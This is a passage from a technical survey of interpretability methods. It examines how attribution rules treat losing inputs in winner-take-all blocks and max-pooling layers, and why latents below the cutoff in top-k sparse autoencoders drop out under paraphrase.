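Gutheil and colleagues also used blocks that were larger than necessary, with ten units for factors with three to nine categories. Four of five runs solved the tasks perfectly, and in those runs several units could share a category. Whenever the category was present, at least one of them was active. One of these units may be silent while its category is present because another unit for the same category has won. The category is absent only if the whole set is silent.

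### Naming units from their wins

Labels for the units of competitive networks have a similar weakness. Panousis and Chatzis (2023), in *DISCOVER*, put winner-take-all blocks into image classifiers and named the units automatically using CLIP, a model that measures how well text matches an image. They recorded each unit's outputs over a large set of images, then chose the word or phrase whose CLIP scores over those images best fitted the outputs.

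These blocks make a network easier to examine because far fewer units are active. In a small vision transformer with blocks of 16, only 48 of the 768 units in the last block layer are active on any image, whereas about 98% are active in the ordinary version. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 72.2% to 71.1%. With a vocabulary of 20,000 common words, the names were also slightly closer to the names of the image classes, with an average similarity of 0.65 instead of 0.61.

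However, the recorded output is zero on every image where the unit lost. A unit that wins on foxes and comes a close second on wolves may be named "fox", because its high scores on wolves are not recorded. If masking the winner makes that unit respond to a new image, its name is a poor guide to what it detected, since the name comes from images on which it won. Names based on the units' scores would be better for interpreting knock-outs.

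A win can also be weak evidence that a concept is present. On one ImageNet photograph, the strongest of the 48 winners was named "fluffy/white appearance" and had an output of 11.6. The winners also included "egg-laying mammal" at 0.37 and "black/tan coat" at 0.08, presumably because every block must have a winner. Three of the winners that Panousis and Chatzis list share the name "large/fluffy white dog". If a fourth unit with that name had lost in its own block, its zero would not have meant that the photograph had no white dog.

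### Winners drawn at random

In these networks, the block turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax and draws the winner at random, so the highest score doesn't always win. Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, used such blocks to protect networks against inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. Under one standard attack, a digit classifier was 90.0% accurate with random winners, 30.2% when the highest score always won and 8.2% with ReLUs.

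A unit can then also output zero by chance. For scores of 5, 4.9, 4.8 and −1, the winning probabilities are about 37%, 33%, 30% and 0.1%, so even the unit with the highest score outputs zero on 63% of runs. Panousis and Chatzis run the network four times on each input and average the final outputs, but this unit would still output zero all four times in about 16% of cases.

The probabilities are a better guide than the draws, and a single run gives the scores needed to calculate them. As with noisy routers, they have to be read together with the sign of the score. In a block with scores of −1 and −3, the first unit wins 88% of the time even though its negative score gives no evidence that its concept is present.

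When the winner is random, masking one unit affects both close losers. Masking unit 1 raises unit 2's chance of winning from 33% to 52% and unit 3's from 30% to 47%. The comparison has to use probabilities or many draws, because two runs can have different winners even with no unit masked.

In some networks, the units in a block are about equally likely to win. Panousis and colleagues looked at one layer of a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. With blocks of four, each unit's average chance of winning was around 25% for every class, so a zero from any unit carried almost no information about the class. Averages like these could hide clear winners on individual images. But the network was only 51% accurate, compared with 87% for the same design with blocks of two, which suggests that the competition was uninformative on individual images too.

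## Max-pooling and credit for the inputs that lose

A max-pooling layer keeps only the strongest response in each small region of the layer before it. In image networks the region, or window, is often a square of 2 × 2 neighbouring positions, and the layer passes on the largest of the four activations:

$$y = \max(x_1, \dots, x_n).$$

Max-pooling computes the same function as a maxout block, but its inputs normally come from one detector applied at several positions, rather than from different units that may detect different things, so all the rivals represent the same concept. Suppose a text classifier has a detector for words about space travel and pools its activations over a whole document. The word "orbit" appears twice, scoring 4 the first time and 3 the second because the surrounding words differ. The pool outputs 4, so the output still reflects the concept, but the second "orbit"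 has no effect on it. If an attribution map then gives the second "orbit" zero credit, a reader can't tell whether the detector didn't respond to it or responded less strongly than it did to the first.

Attribution rules for max-pooling show which inputs produced the pooled output, but people often misread them as explaining why a given input lost.

The running example is a window with inputs 4, 3 and 1 and a baseline of 0. The inputs come from a ReLU layer, so none is negative, and 0 means that the detector did not respond. The comparison window has inputs 4, 0 and 0. Both windows output 4, but the losing detectors responded only in the first. A rule that gives the same credits in both cases can't distinguish suppression from absence.

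### Rules that give everything to the winner

The simplest rule multiplies each input by its gradient:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}.$$

The gradient of a maximum is 1 for the winner and 0 for every other input, so multiplying each input by its gradient gives credits of 4, 0 and 0. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) interprets this product as requiring that an input be present and that the function react to it. The input of 3 is present, but the output doesn't react to it. The paper also shows that these products add up to the output for any piecewise linear function that doubles when its inputs double, and the maximum is such a function.

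*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the network's output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides the credit it receives among its own inputs, so that the total stays the same. When Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015, they used a winner-take-all rule for max-pooling. If credit $R$ arrives at the pool, then

$$R_i = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } x_i = \max_j x_j, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

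With $R = 4$ this also gives 4, 0 and 0. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) points out that during training, the error signal passing back through a max-pool also reaches only the winning input.

Integrated gradients, which follows a straight path from a baseline $\tilde{x}$, has the formula

$$R_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\big(\tilde{x} + t(x - \tilde{x})\big)\, dt.$$

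With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the losing inputs no credit here, even though people often choose it because it uses gradients from more than one point. The inputs along the path are $4t$, $3t$ and $t$, so the first is always the largest and the credits are again 4, 0 and 0. A losing input gets credit only if it is the largest on some part of the path. If the baseline is 0, 2 and 0 instead, the second input is the largest for the first two thirds of the path, and the credits are 1.33, 0.67 and 0. They add up to 2 because the output rises only from 2 to 4.

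DeepLIFT, the reference-based method of Shrikumar and colleagues, divides the change in the output, $\Delta y$, into contributions $C_i$ that add up to it. It then divides each contribution by the change in its input to get a multiplier, $C_i / \Delta x_i$, and chains these multipliers through the layers like gradients. DeepSHAP, part of the SHAP software package, uses the multipliers to approximate Shapley values by averaging the contributions over several reference inputs. *ONNXExplainer* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) describes its max-pooling rule. Let $y$ be the pool's output on the actual example, $y^0$ its output on the reference, and $c$ the larger of the two. The pool input that is largest on the actual example gets $c - y^0$, the one that is largest on the reference gets $y - c$, and the others get nothing.

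For inputs of 4, 3 and 1 with a reference of all zeros, $c = 4$. The winner gets 4 and the reference's winner gets 0, so the credits are again 4, 0 and 0. A losing input gets credit only if it won on the reference. If the reference were 0, 5 and 0, the output would fall from 5 to 4, and the second input would get a credit of −1.

The DeepSHAP result is easy to misread because its outputs are called Shapley values. The exact Shapley values in the running example are 2.33, 1.33 and 0.33, so the approximation gives the winner 1.67 too much and the losers nothing. Zhao and colleagues compared their own implementation with SHAP's on 500 images, and for VGG19, an image classifier with max-pooling layers, 99.5% of the values agreed within a tight tolerance. This is good evidence that the two programs apply the same rule, but it doesn't test whether the rule's results are close to the exact values.

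Winner-take-all has remained the usual practice in LRP. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) uses it for max-pooling, and *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (2021) describes it as the common choice. Recent work differs mainly in how it handles ties. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), which explains predictions of how long equipment will last, pools over time steps and splits the credit equally among those tied for the maximum. If the total credit is 4, inputs of 4, 4 and 1 get 2, 2 and 0, while inputs of 4, 3.99 and 1 get 4, 0 and 0.

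### Removing one input at a time

*Leave-one-out* sets one input to its baseline and measures how far the output falls:

$$R_i = y(x) - y(x \text{ with } x_i = \tilde{x}_i).$$

Removing the first input lowers the output from 4 to 3, while removing either of the others leaves it at 4, so the credits are 1, 0 and 0. For inputs of 4, 0 and 0, the credits are 4, 0 and 0. The method therefore detects the runner-up's absence, but only through a change in the winner's credit. If the baseline is 0 and no input is negative, the winner's credit equals its margin over the runner-up.

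Leave-one-out perfectly predicts the effect of any single deletion, since that is what it measures, but it is much worse at predicting the effect of combined deletions. Removing the first two inputs together lowers the output by 3, but their credits add up to only 1. If two inputs tie at 4, neither gets any credit, because each can replace the other. If a method like LRP, which has to pass all the credit down to the next layer, used leave-one-out at a pool like this, most of the credit would disappear.

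### Rules that share the output

Montavon and colleagues recommend dividing the credit in proportion to the activations:

$$R_i = \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}\, R.$$

The activations in the example add up to 8, so the credits are 2, 1.5 and 0.5. If the activations were 4, 0 and 0, the largest input would get all the credit.

This rule treats a maximum as if it were an average. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) derives the same proportions for average-pooling, where they are exact. The average of 4, 3 and 1 is 2.67, to which the three inputs contribute 1.33, 1 and 0.33. Multiplying these contributions by 1.5 makes them add up to 4 and gives the proportional credits for the maximum. Montavon and colleagues advise people who plan to use LRP to build their networks with sum- or average-pooling.

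The difference between a maximum and an average matters most when there are many weak losers. In a 3 × 3 window with one input of 4 and eight inputs of 1, the proportional rule gives the winner 1.33 and the losers a total of 2.67, although the output would still be 4 without them. The rule also requires non-negative inputs. For inputs of 4, −3 and −0.9, which add up to 0.1, it gives credits of 160, −120 and −36.

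A softmax-weighted rule handles negative inputs without trouble:

$$R_i = \frac{e^{\beta x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta x_j}}\, R.$$

Here $\beta$ is the inverse temperature and controls how strongly the rule favours the winner. At $\beta = 1$ the credits for 4, 3 and 1 are about 2.82, 1.04 and 0.14. As $\beta$ grows the rule approaches winner-take-all, and at $\beta = 0$ each input gets a third of the credit.

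Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, derived this rule while working out why a clustering algorithm puts a data point in one cluster and not another. They rewrote the algorithm as a neural network with *soft* pooling layers, which compute

$$y = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_j e^{\beta x_j}$$

or the corresponding soft minimum. If every input falls by the same amount, a soft maximum falls by that amount too. They therefore chose as their reference the point where all the inputs have dropped equally far and the output is zero. Every input has moved the same distance from this reference, so only the gradient decides the shares, and the gradients of a soft maximum are the softmax weights.

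In Kauffmann and colleagues' network, the losing inputs affect the output. The soft maximum of 4, 3 and 1 at $\beta = 1$ is 4.35, and the excess over 4 comes from the losers. An ordinary max-pool has no such excess, so the derivation doesn't justify using the same weights there. The choice of $\beta$ also becomes arbitrary, because a hard maximum has nothing comparable to the cluster probabilities that Kauffmann and colleagues could use to set it. They chose a value at which the clustering model's highest cluster probability averaged about 0.9 for most of their models.

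The choice of reference also explains why inputs with no evidence still get a little credit. For inputs of 4, 0 and 0, the credits are 3.86, 0.07 and 0.07. An input of 0 isn't neutral under this rule, because its reference value is about −4. A small positive credit therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the detector found something.

### The Shapley value of a maximum

The three inputs in the example can be added in six orders. With a baseline of 0, the first input raises the output by 4 in the two orders where it comes first, by 3 in the one order where only the third input precedes it, and by 1 in the three orders where the second input precedes it. Its Shapley value is the average of these increases over the six orders, 14/6 or about 2.33.

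For a maximum there is a shortcut that avoids going through the orders. Sort the inputs from largest to smallest as $x_{(1)} \ge \dots \ge x_{(n)} \ge 0$ and set $x_{(n+1)} = 0$. The Shapley value of the input in place $i$ is

$$\phi_{(i)} = \sum_{j=i}^{n} \frac{x_{(j)} - x_{(j+1)}}{j}.$$

The formula cuts the output into horizontal slices and divides each slice equally among the inputs that reach it. All three inputs reach the slice from 0 to 1, so each gets 0.33. Two inputs reach the slice from 1 to 3 and get 1 each. Only the winner reaches the slice from 3 to 4, so it gets the full 1. The totals are 2.33, 1.33 and 0.33. Economists use the same calculation to share the cost of a runway among airlines whose planes need different runway lengths.

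Weak losers can't outweigh the winner under this rule. In the 3 × 3 window with one 4 and eight 1s, the winner gets 3.11 and each loser gets 0.11. The formula also takes little compute because it only requires sorting the inputs. However, using exact Shapley values at every pool doesn't produce exact Shapley values for the pixels, because inputs also interact in the other layers.

For two inputs, LRP can arrive at the Shapley value by a different route. Montavon and colleagues write the maximum of two non-negative inputs as a small ReLU network:

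$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x_2 - x_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x_1 + x_2).$$

For inputs of 4 and 3, the three terms are 0.5, 0 and 3.5. The version of LRP they favour passes credit only along positive weights, in proportion to each input's contribution. The 0.5 goes entirely to the first input, and the 3.5 splits into 2 and 1.5. The totals, 2.5 and 1.5, equal the Shapley values, and this holds for any two non-negative inputs. Their proportional rule for pooling layers would give 2.29 and 1.71 here. The credit LRP assigns for a maximum therefore depends on whether the network computes it in a pooling layer or with ReLU neurons.

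The table compares the rules on both windows, and on a third where two inputs tie.

| Rule | 4, 3, 1 | 4, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 4, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 | depends on tie-breaking |
| Winner-take-all LRP | 4, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 | depends on tie-breaking |
| Integrated gradients | 4, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 | depends on tie-breaking |
| DeepSHAP | 4, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 | depends on tie-breaking |
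| Leave-one-out | 1, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Proportional | 2, 1.5, 0.5 | 4, 0, 0 | 1.78, 1.78, 0.44 |
| Softmax, $\beta = 1$ | 2.82, 1.04, 0.14 | 3.86, 0.07, 0.07 | 1.95, 1.95, 0.10 |
| Shapley | 2.33, 1.33, 0.33 | 4, 0, 0 | 1.83, 1.83, 0.33 |

The first four rules don't distinguish between the first two windows. Only the proportional and Shapley rules give a losing input positive credit exactly when its activation is positive.

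### Should losers get credit?

One argument for crediting losing inputs is that they can replace the winner. If the first "orbit" were removed from the document, the detector's pooled output would fall only from 4 to 3, but an attribution map that gives that word all the credit would lead a reader to expect the detection to disappear.

Another argument is continuity. Montavon and colleagues ask that two nearly identical inputs have nearly identical explanations, provided that the function itself is continuous. They measure the failure by comparing the change in the credits with the distance between the inputs:

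$$\max_{x \ne x'} \frac{\lVert R(x) - R(x') \rVert_1}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2}.$$

When two inputs change from 4 and 3.99 to 3.99 and 4, the output stays at 4. Under winner-take-all, the credits change from 4 and 0 to 0 and 4. The ratio of credit change to input change is about 566, and it grows without limit as the gap between the inputs shrinks. The Shapley credits change from 2.005 and 1.995 to 1.995 and 2.005, a ratio of about 1.4.

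Such jumps can happen in practice when an object shifts slightly in the picture and a neighbouring position becomes the winner. Montavon and colleagues moved a handwritten "2" from left to right across the input of a convolutional network. The network's output changed fairly little, but the credits from the gradient-based methods varied sharply, while LRP's changed much more smoothly. Max-pooling is not the only cause, because the network's ReLUs also make the gradient jump.

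Researchers disagree about how much these jumps contribute to the noise in attribution maps. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, doubt that the jumps are the main cause. They trained a network on photographs whose top left corner they had replaced with random pixels, and its gradient maps still highlighted the corner, although it carried no information about the class. They attribute this to irrelevant features passing through the ReLUs. They still use the proportional rule for max-pooling as an optional way to make their own maps look better. A better-looking map is only weak evidence for a rule, because spreading credit over neighbouring positions smooths a map whether or not those positions mattered.

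The main objection to crediting losing inputs is that they did not affect the output. The second input could fall from 3 to 0, or rise to 3.9, and the pool would still output 4. Someone who edits an image to change a prediction may therefore see no effect if they start with a region whose only credit comes from losing inputs. The second input's credit of 1.33 describes what it would have contributed if some or all of its rivals had been missing.

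This objection is decisive if the aim is to describe the path the signal took on one run. It is weaker if the aim is to describe what the output depends on, because the output would still have been 3 without the winner, so crediting the winner with the full 4 is also misleading. Nearby inputs to a pool also often respond to overlapping patches of the image. If both respond to a dog's snout, covering the snout would lower the winner and the runner-up together, and the output could fall by much more than the margin of 1. Sharing the credit between the two positions is therefore reasonable when the question is about the snout, even though neither position is necessary on its own.

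### What the tests measure

The standard numerical test is *pixel-flipping*, which removes features in order of their credit, from highest to lowest, and records how fast the output falls. An explanation scores better if the output falls faster. For the inputs 4, 3 and 1, a rule that ranks them in that order produces outputs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Under winner-take-all the two losers tie at zero, so the test might remove the 1 before the 3, and the outputs would then be 4, 3, 3 and 0. The test gives a slight advantage to rules that rank the losers. But it uses only the ranking, so it can't distinguish between the proportional, softmax and Shapley credits, which all rank these inputs the same way.

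Published comparisons also don't show which rule for the maximum works best, because they vary much more than that rule. In the two studies described here, the methods differed in several layers. Montavon and colleagues found that LRP beat two gradient-based methods at pixel-flipping on handwritten digits. Kauffmann and colleagues found that their method beat gradient times input but lost to integrated gradients, which had the advantage of sharing the test's reference point.

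*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives the most detailed recent figures. It describes attribution as a game between two players who move backward through the network from its output. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues to one of the neuron's inputs, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. An input's credit depends on how often the players reach it, with each route weighted by the connections along it. With suitable rules for the players, the game reproduces gradients or a broad family of LRP rules.

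At a max-pool, the player chooses the input with the largest value, or the first one listed if several tie. The move is certain and carries no extra weighting, so all the credit goes to that input, which is the winner-take-all rule. The paper presents its games as one of many ways to represent a network, so this result shows that winner-take-all fits into a consistent scheme, but it doesn't show whether another rule would be better.

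One version of the game uses a temperature $\tau$ to soften the players' choices in the linear layers, but not at the pools. Softening the pools the same way would give each input a share proportional to $x_i^{1/\tau}$. This is the proportional rule at $\tau = 1$ and becomes winner-take-all as $\tau$ approaches 0. At $\tau = 0.5$, inputs of 4, 3 and 1 would get credits of 2.46, 1.38 and 0.15.

In the paper's temperature results, concentrated credit picked out the object better but was much less stable, which fits the continuity argument. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer without max-pooling, the share of credit inside the object's outline fell from 0.723 at $\tau = 0.3$ to 0.461 at $\tau = 1$. A measure of how much the map changes when the image changes slightly was 0.166 for the standard rule with $\tau = 1$ and 0.729 for the version tuned to highlight the object, which used $\tau = 0.4$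 and also differed in other settings. On VGG-16, which has max-pooling layers, the best version of the game placed 0.685 of its credit on the object, compared with 0.613 for an established LRP rule, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pools either.

### Why an input lost

Suppose the winner in the running example rises from 4 to 10 and the other inputs stay at 3 and 1. The second input's margin falls from −1 to −7, so it is no longer a near miss. Its Shapley credit stays at 1.33 because it reaches the same slices. Its proportional credit rises from 1.5 to 2.14 because it keeps a sizeable share of a larger output. Its softmax credit falls from 1.04 to about 0.01. All three are defensible ways to divide the output, but none reliably shows how close the input came to winning.

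The margin directly measures how far a losing input is behind the winner. Finding which earlier features put it behind requires attributing the margin rather than the pooled output, as Lasy and colleagues do for experts.

For a single pool, the credits add little to the scores, even for the narrower task of telling absence from suppression. A positive Shapley credit for a losing input means only that its activation was above the baseline, which anyone with access to the activations can check directly. Sharing the credit is more useful when a method passes it further back, because the features behind the second "orbit" can then appear on the map.

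A credit of zero is still ambiguous because the inputs to the pool have already been through a ReLU. In the window with inputs of 4, 0 and 0, one of the zeros could come from a position where inhibiting inputs cancelled strong evidence for the concept. Every rule that starts from the pooled activations treats that position as empty or nearly empty.

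## Latents below the cutoff in top-k sparse autoencoders

A max-pool lets one input through, while a top-k sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets through $k$ latents, often 32 to 128 out of a dictionary of thousands, and sets the rest to zero. Some of the zeroed latents have positive scores just below the cutoff, so the simple rule would attribute their zeros to rival suppression. This inference is less reliable in an SAE than in the three-unit block, because a latent can get a positive score from a concept that belongs to another latent.

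### From scores to reconstruction

An SAE takes in $x$, the list of activations that a model produces at one point for one token or image. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, write out the top-k version in four steps:

1. Encode: $\pi = W_e(x - b_d) + b_e$ gives one score per latent.
2. Rectify: $a = \max(\pi, 0)$ replaces negative scores with zero.
3. Select: $z$ keeps the $k$ largest entries of $a$ and sets the others to zero.
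4. Decode: $\hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$ rebuilds the input from the selected entries.

Each column of $W_d$ is the *direction* of one latent, the pattern of activations that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$.

Reading the discarded scores requires saving $\pi$, because $a$ has already been through the ReLU. Some programs, including the one in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), select the top k latents before applying the ReLU, but the outputs are the same.

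Jacquier and colleagues point out that the reconstruction error does not directly constrain the discarded scores, just as losing units in a winner-take-all block get no error signal. As a result, nothing pushes a losing latent's score towards zero when its concept is absent.

Jacquier and colleagues tried such a push by penalizing positive scores below the cutoff, but only for latents that made the cutoff somewhere in the same batch. The latents became more consistent, meaning that the images activating a given latent were more similar to one another. With one image model and $k = 32$, this similarity rose from 0.346 to 0.474 with no loss in reconstruction quality. With another model, it rose only from 0.586 to 0.594. The improvement suggests that some of the positive scores below the cutoff in an ordinary top-k SAE don't reflect real evidence for the latent's concept. But the penalty applies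 to all of these scores, so it would also lower the scores of latents that have real evidence and narrowly miss the cutoff.

### Thresholds that ignore the rivals

Two popular kinds of SAE do not rank latents when in use. One of them, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), ranks them only during training. It ranks the scores across a batch of $n$ inputs and keeps the $n \times k$ largest, so an input with many high scores can have more than $k$ active latents. In the paper's tests, the number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80 per token. During training, a latent can be set to zero because a latent on an unrelated text scored higher.

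After training, they replace the ranking with a fixed threshold $\theta$, the smallest positive activation that survived in a batch, averaged over many batches. Latent $i$ then outputs

$$f_i = \begin{cases} \pi_i & \text{if } \pi_i > \theta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A JumpReLU SAE uses the same formula but learns a separate threshold for each latent. The pseudo-code in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) computes each threshold as the exponential of a learned number, so the threshold is always above zero.

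In these SAEs, removing a latent's rivals does not change whether it fires. If the threshold $\theta$ is 2 and two latents score 5 and 1.5, removing the stronger latent leaves the other at 1.5, still below the threshold, so no rival on this input caused its zero output. Rivals helped set the threshold during training, and inhibiting inputs can still lower a score, but a positive score below the threshold means only that the evidence was too weak.

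*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains why the threshold should be above zero. When a latent's concept is absent, the other contents of the input still push its score slightly above or below zero. With a threshold of zero, the latent would be active on about half of such inputs. An ordinary ReLU can raise the threshold through a negative bias, but this also subtracts the same amount from every activation, so the activation understates the concept's strength when it is present. A JumpReLU avoids this by outputting the full score whenever it exceeds the threshold.

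The same scatter occurs in top-k SAEs. Unless the encoder's bias is clearly negative, a small positive score below the cutoff is therefore very weak evidence that the concept is present, and the simple rule of counting any positive score as evidence is too loose.

A latent's score can also stay raised after the text has moved on from its concept. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that after a latent had been active, the model's activations on later tokens stayed aligned with the latent's decoder direction. The alignment lasted longer in natural documents than in documents assembled from unrelated sentences. This alignment is not quite the same as the encoder's score, but a positive score on a silent latent may well reflect something mentioned several words earlier.

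### Dropping out under paraphrase

Huang and colleagues measured the *sensitivity* of a latent, which is the probability that a latent active on a text is also active on a paraphrase of it. This probability should usually be high, since the two texts mean the same thing. They took the idea from *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025), which used newly written texts similar to those that activate a latent.

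Huang and colleagues trained top-k SAEs on 10 million token activations from the eighth layer of GPT-2 small. They had GPT-4o write two paraphrases of each of 150 texts, checked them by hand, and kept the 295 that preserved the meaning. They used about half of these for evaluation. They grouped the latents by how often each was active and called a latent rare if it was active on 0.5% to 5% of activations.

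In one comparison, the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 12,288 latents and $k$ grew from 32 to 128. Sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare latents and from 0.998 to 0.956 for common latents, which are active at least half the time. To find out which change mattered, Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare latents at each setting.

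| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ = 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width = 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Width made almost no difference to sensitivity, but sensitivity was clearly lower at larger $k$. Reconstruction improved as $k$ increased, with the error at the largest width falling from 1.35 to 0.89.

However, the averages don't cover comparable latents. On average, a latent is active on at most $k$/width of inputs, which is 0.26% for the widest dictionary with $k = 32$ and 4.2% for the narrowest with $k = 128$. So the rare group contains unusually active latents in the first SAE and typical ones in the second. This weakens the comparison between settings, but it doesn't explain why rare latents drop out so often in all of them.

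Huang and colleagues attribute the dropouts to scores near the cutoff being so close together when $k$ is large that a small change in wording can reorder them. In one example, a latent ranked last of the 128 active latents on a sentence about the band BIGBANG, with a margin of 0.022, and fell to rank 155 when the sentence was reworded. To test the explanation more widely, they sorted latents into eight groups by their margin on the original text. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest from it.

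### Outranked or below zero

Rivals caused a dropout only if the latent's score was still positive when it fell out of the top k. Huang and colleagues write that they report dropouts caused by the ranking separately from those caused by the ReLU, but none of their tables separates the two.

At large $k$, the cutoff is often negative. Every latent with a positive score is then already among the top $k$, so removing rivals would not activate any silent latent. This limits how many dropouts rivals can have caused at large $k$, where sensitivity is also lowest.

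The table of margins probably includes latents that were never active. Its eight groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly the 37,760 latents that would be selected with $k = 128$ and 295 pairs of texts. If the table left out selected latents that the ReLU had zeroed on the original text, the total should be noticeably smaller. These latents would mostly be near the cutoff, and counting them as dropouts would inflate the 94.1%.

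Another result in the paper supports this suspicion. Huang and colleagues calculate the probability that a latent that dropped out had a smaller margin than one that stayed active. Chance would be 0.5, and they find 0.728 for the main layer and between 0.747 and 0.850 for six other layers. The rates in the eight groups would imply at least 0.86 for the main layer, so the two results probably don't cover the same cases. At 0.728, the margin predicts dropout better than chance, but much less well than a fall from 94.1% to 0.6% suggests.

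In the table's fourth group, 67.7% of latents dropped out, yet the group's average rank on the paraphrase was 99, well inside the top 128. If every dropout had fallen below rank 128, the latents that stayed active would have needed an average rank of about 37 or better, compared with the group's average of 72 on the original text. More likely, many of the dropouts stayed in the top 128 but had non-positive scores. The ReLU therefore probably caused a substantial share of the dropouts at $k = 128$, though we can't tell from the published figures how large that share was.

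A small margin also predicts dropout in an SAE that doesn't rank its latents. Huang and colleagues found that, in a public JumpReLU SAE for Google's open model Gemma-2-9B, 61.8% of the latents nearest their thresholds dropped out, compared with 1.5% of those farthest away. Any unit with a cutoff will cross it more often if it starts nearby, so a link between margin and dropout isn't evidence of rivals.

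### Training latents to keep their rank

Huang and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a repair. They added a training loss for each latent $i$ that is active on a text $x$, based on its score on the paraphrase $x'$:

$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\big),$$

where $a_i$ is here the score before the ReLU and $B$ is a soft average of the eight scores just below the cutoff on the paraphrase. The loss is zero once the latent beats that average by $\gamma = 0.01$. They compared it with several alternatives, including one that rewards agreement between the whole sets of active latents and one that widens the gap at the cutoff on every input. In the table, a text counts as crowded if the gap between the $k$-th and the next score is below 0.01.

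| Training | Sensitivity of rare latents | Crowded texts | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.585 | 54.0% | 0.880 |
| Agreement between active sets | 0.655 | 53.7% | 0.886 |
| Wider gap | 0.428 | 26.8% | 3.584 |
| Ranking repair | 0.707 | 54.4% | 0.888 |

Because they had chosen the repair's settings using these texts, they tested it again on 856 new ones. Sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555, and reconstruction barely changed. This is good evidence that the training works on texts that weren't used to design it.

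Crowding doesn't seem to determine sensitivity. The repair improved sensitivity without making the cutoff less crowded. Widening the gap made the cutoff less crowded but lowered sensitivity, although it also badly damaged the SAE. Between 200,000 and 10 million training tokens, the share of crowded texts in the widest SAE fell from 66.5% to 54.0%, but the sensitivity of its rare latents also fell, from 0.793 to 0.585.

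Much of the repair's effect may also be unspecific. Among rare latents that were active on a text, the repair raised the share that were also active on its paraphrase from 69.0% to 75.5%. It raised the share that were active on a paraphrase of a *different* text nearly as much, from 45.2% to 50.7%. Huang and colleagues mention a separate check that found few false positives on unrelated text, but they give no figures for it.

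On Gemma-2-9B the repair did not help, and sensitivity went from 0.647 to 0.639. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the small share of texts with a crowded cutoff (18.6%), which left the repair little to fix. That is a reasonable explanation of the null result, but it doesn't explain why Gemma's rare latents still dropped out on about 35% of paraphrases. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba, 74.4% of texts were crowded, and the repair raised sensitivity from an already high 0.929 to 0.946. Comparisons between models are only rough, because a gap of 0.01 may mean different things in models whose scores have different scales.

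### What a paraphrase can test

Huang and colleagues encoded the average activation of each text's tokens, although they had trained the SAEs to reconstruct single-token activations. An average over many tokens can contain traces of several concepts without resembling any activation in the training data. This may be why latents that are active on at most 5% of single activations were active on 45.2% of unrelated paraphrases. The repair also trained on averaged activations, so part of its gain may come from adapting to them. Encoding each token separately would show whether a latent was pushed below the cutoff on the token that carries its concept.

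Some latents should output zero after a paraphrase because what they detect is no longer in the text. This happens, for example, when a latent detects the word "transcends" and the paraphrase replaces it with "surpasses". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare latents encode details of wording or grammar, and they leave open whether the latents that drop out represent concepts a person would recognise.

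Tian and colleagues avoided part of this problem by showing a language model texts that activate a latent and asking for similar ones, without describing the latent. The new texts could therefore preserve a particular word if the examples shared it. Human raters judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for real examples. A text can still lack details that people wouldn't notice, but poor test texts are unlikely to explain most failures.

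Tian and colleagues also found insensitive latents in JumpReLU SAEs, where a latent's rivals on the same input cannot set it to zero. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores in one such SAE, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts. This kind of failure can therefore occur without ranking.

### Scores that echo another concept

A latent that becomes active once we remove the winner may be responding only to the winner's concept, as with the two similar units in the face-and-object model.

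Consider two latents with directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, each of length 1, whose overlap is $d_1 \cdot d_2 = 0.6$. For simplicity, let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder and have no bias, so that each latent's score is the overlap between its direction and the input. Only one latent can be active. If the input is $x = 3d_1$, it contains the first concept and none of the second. The scores are

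$$a_1 = 3, \qquad a_2 = 3 \times 0.6 = 1.8.$$

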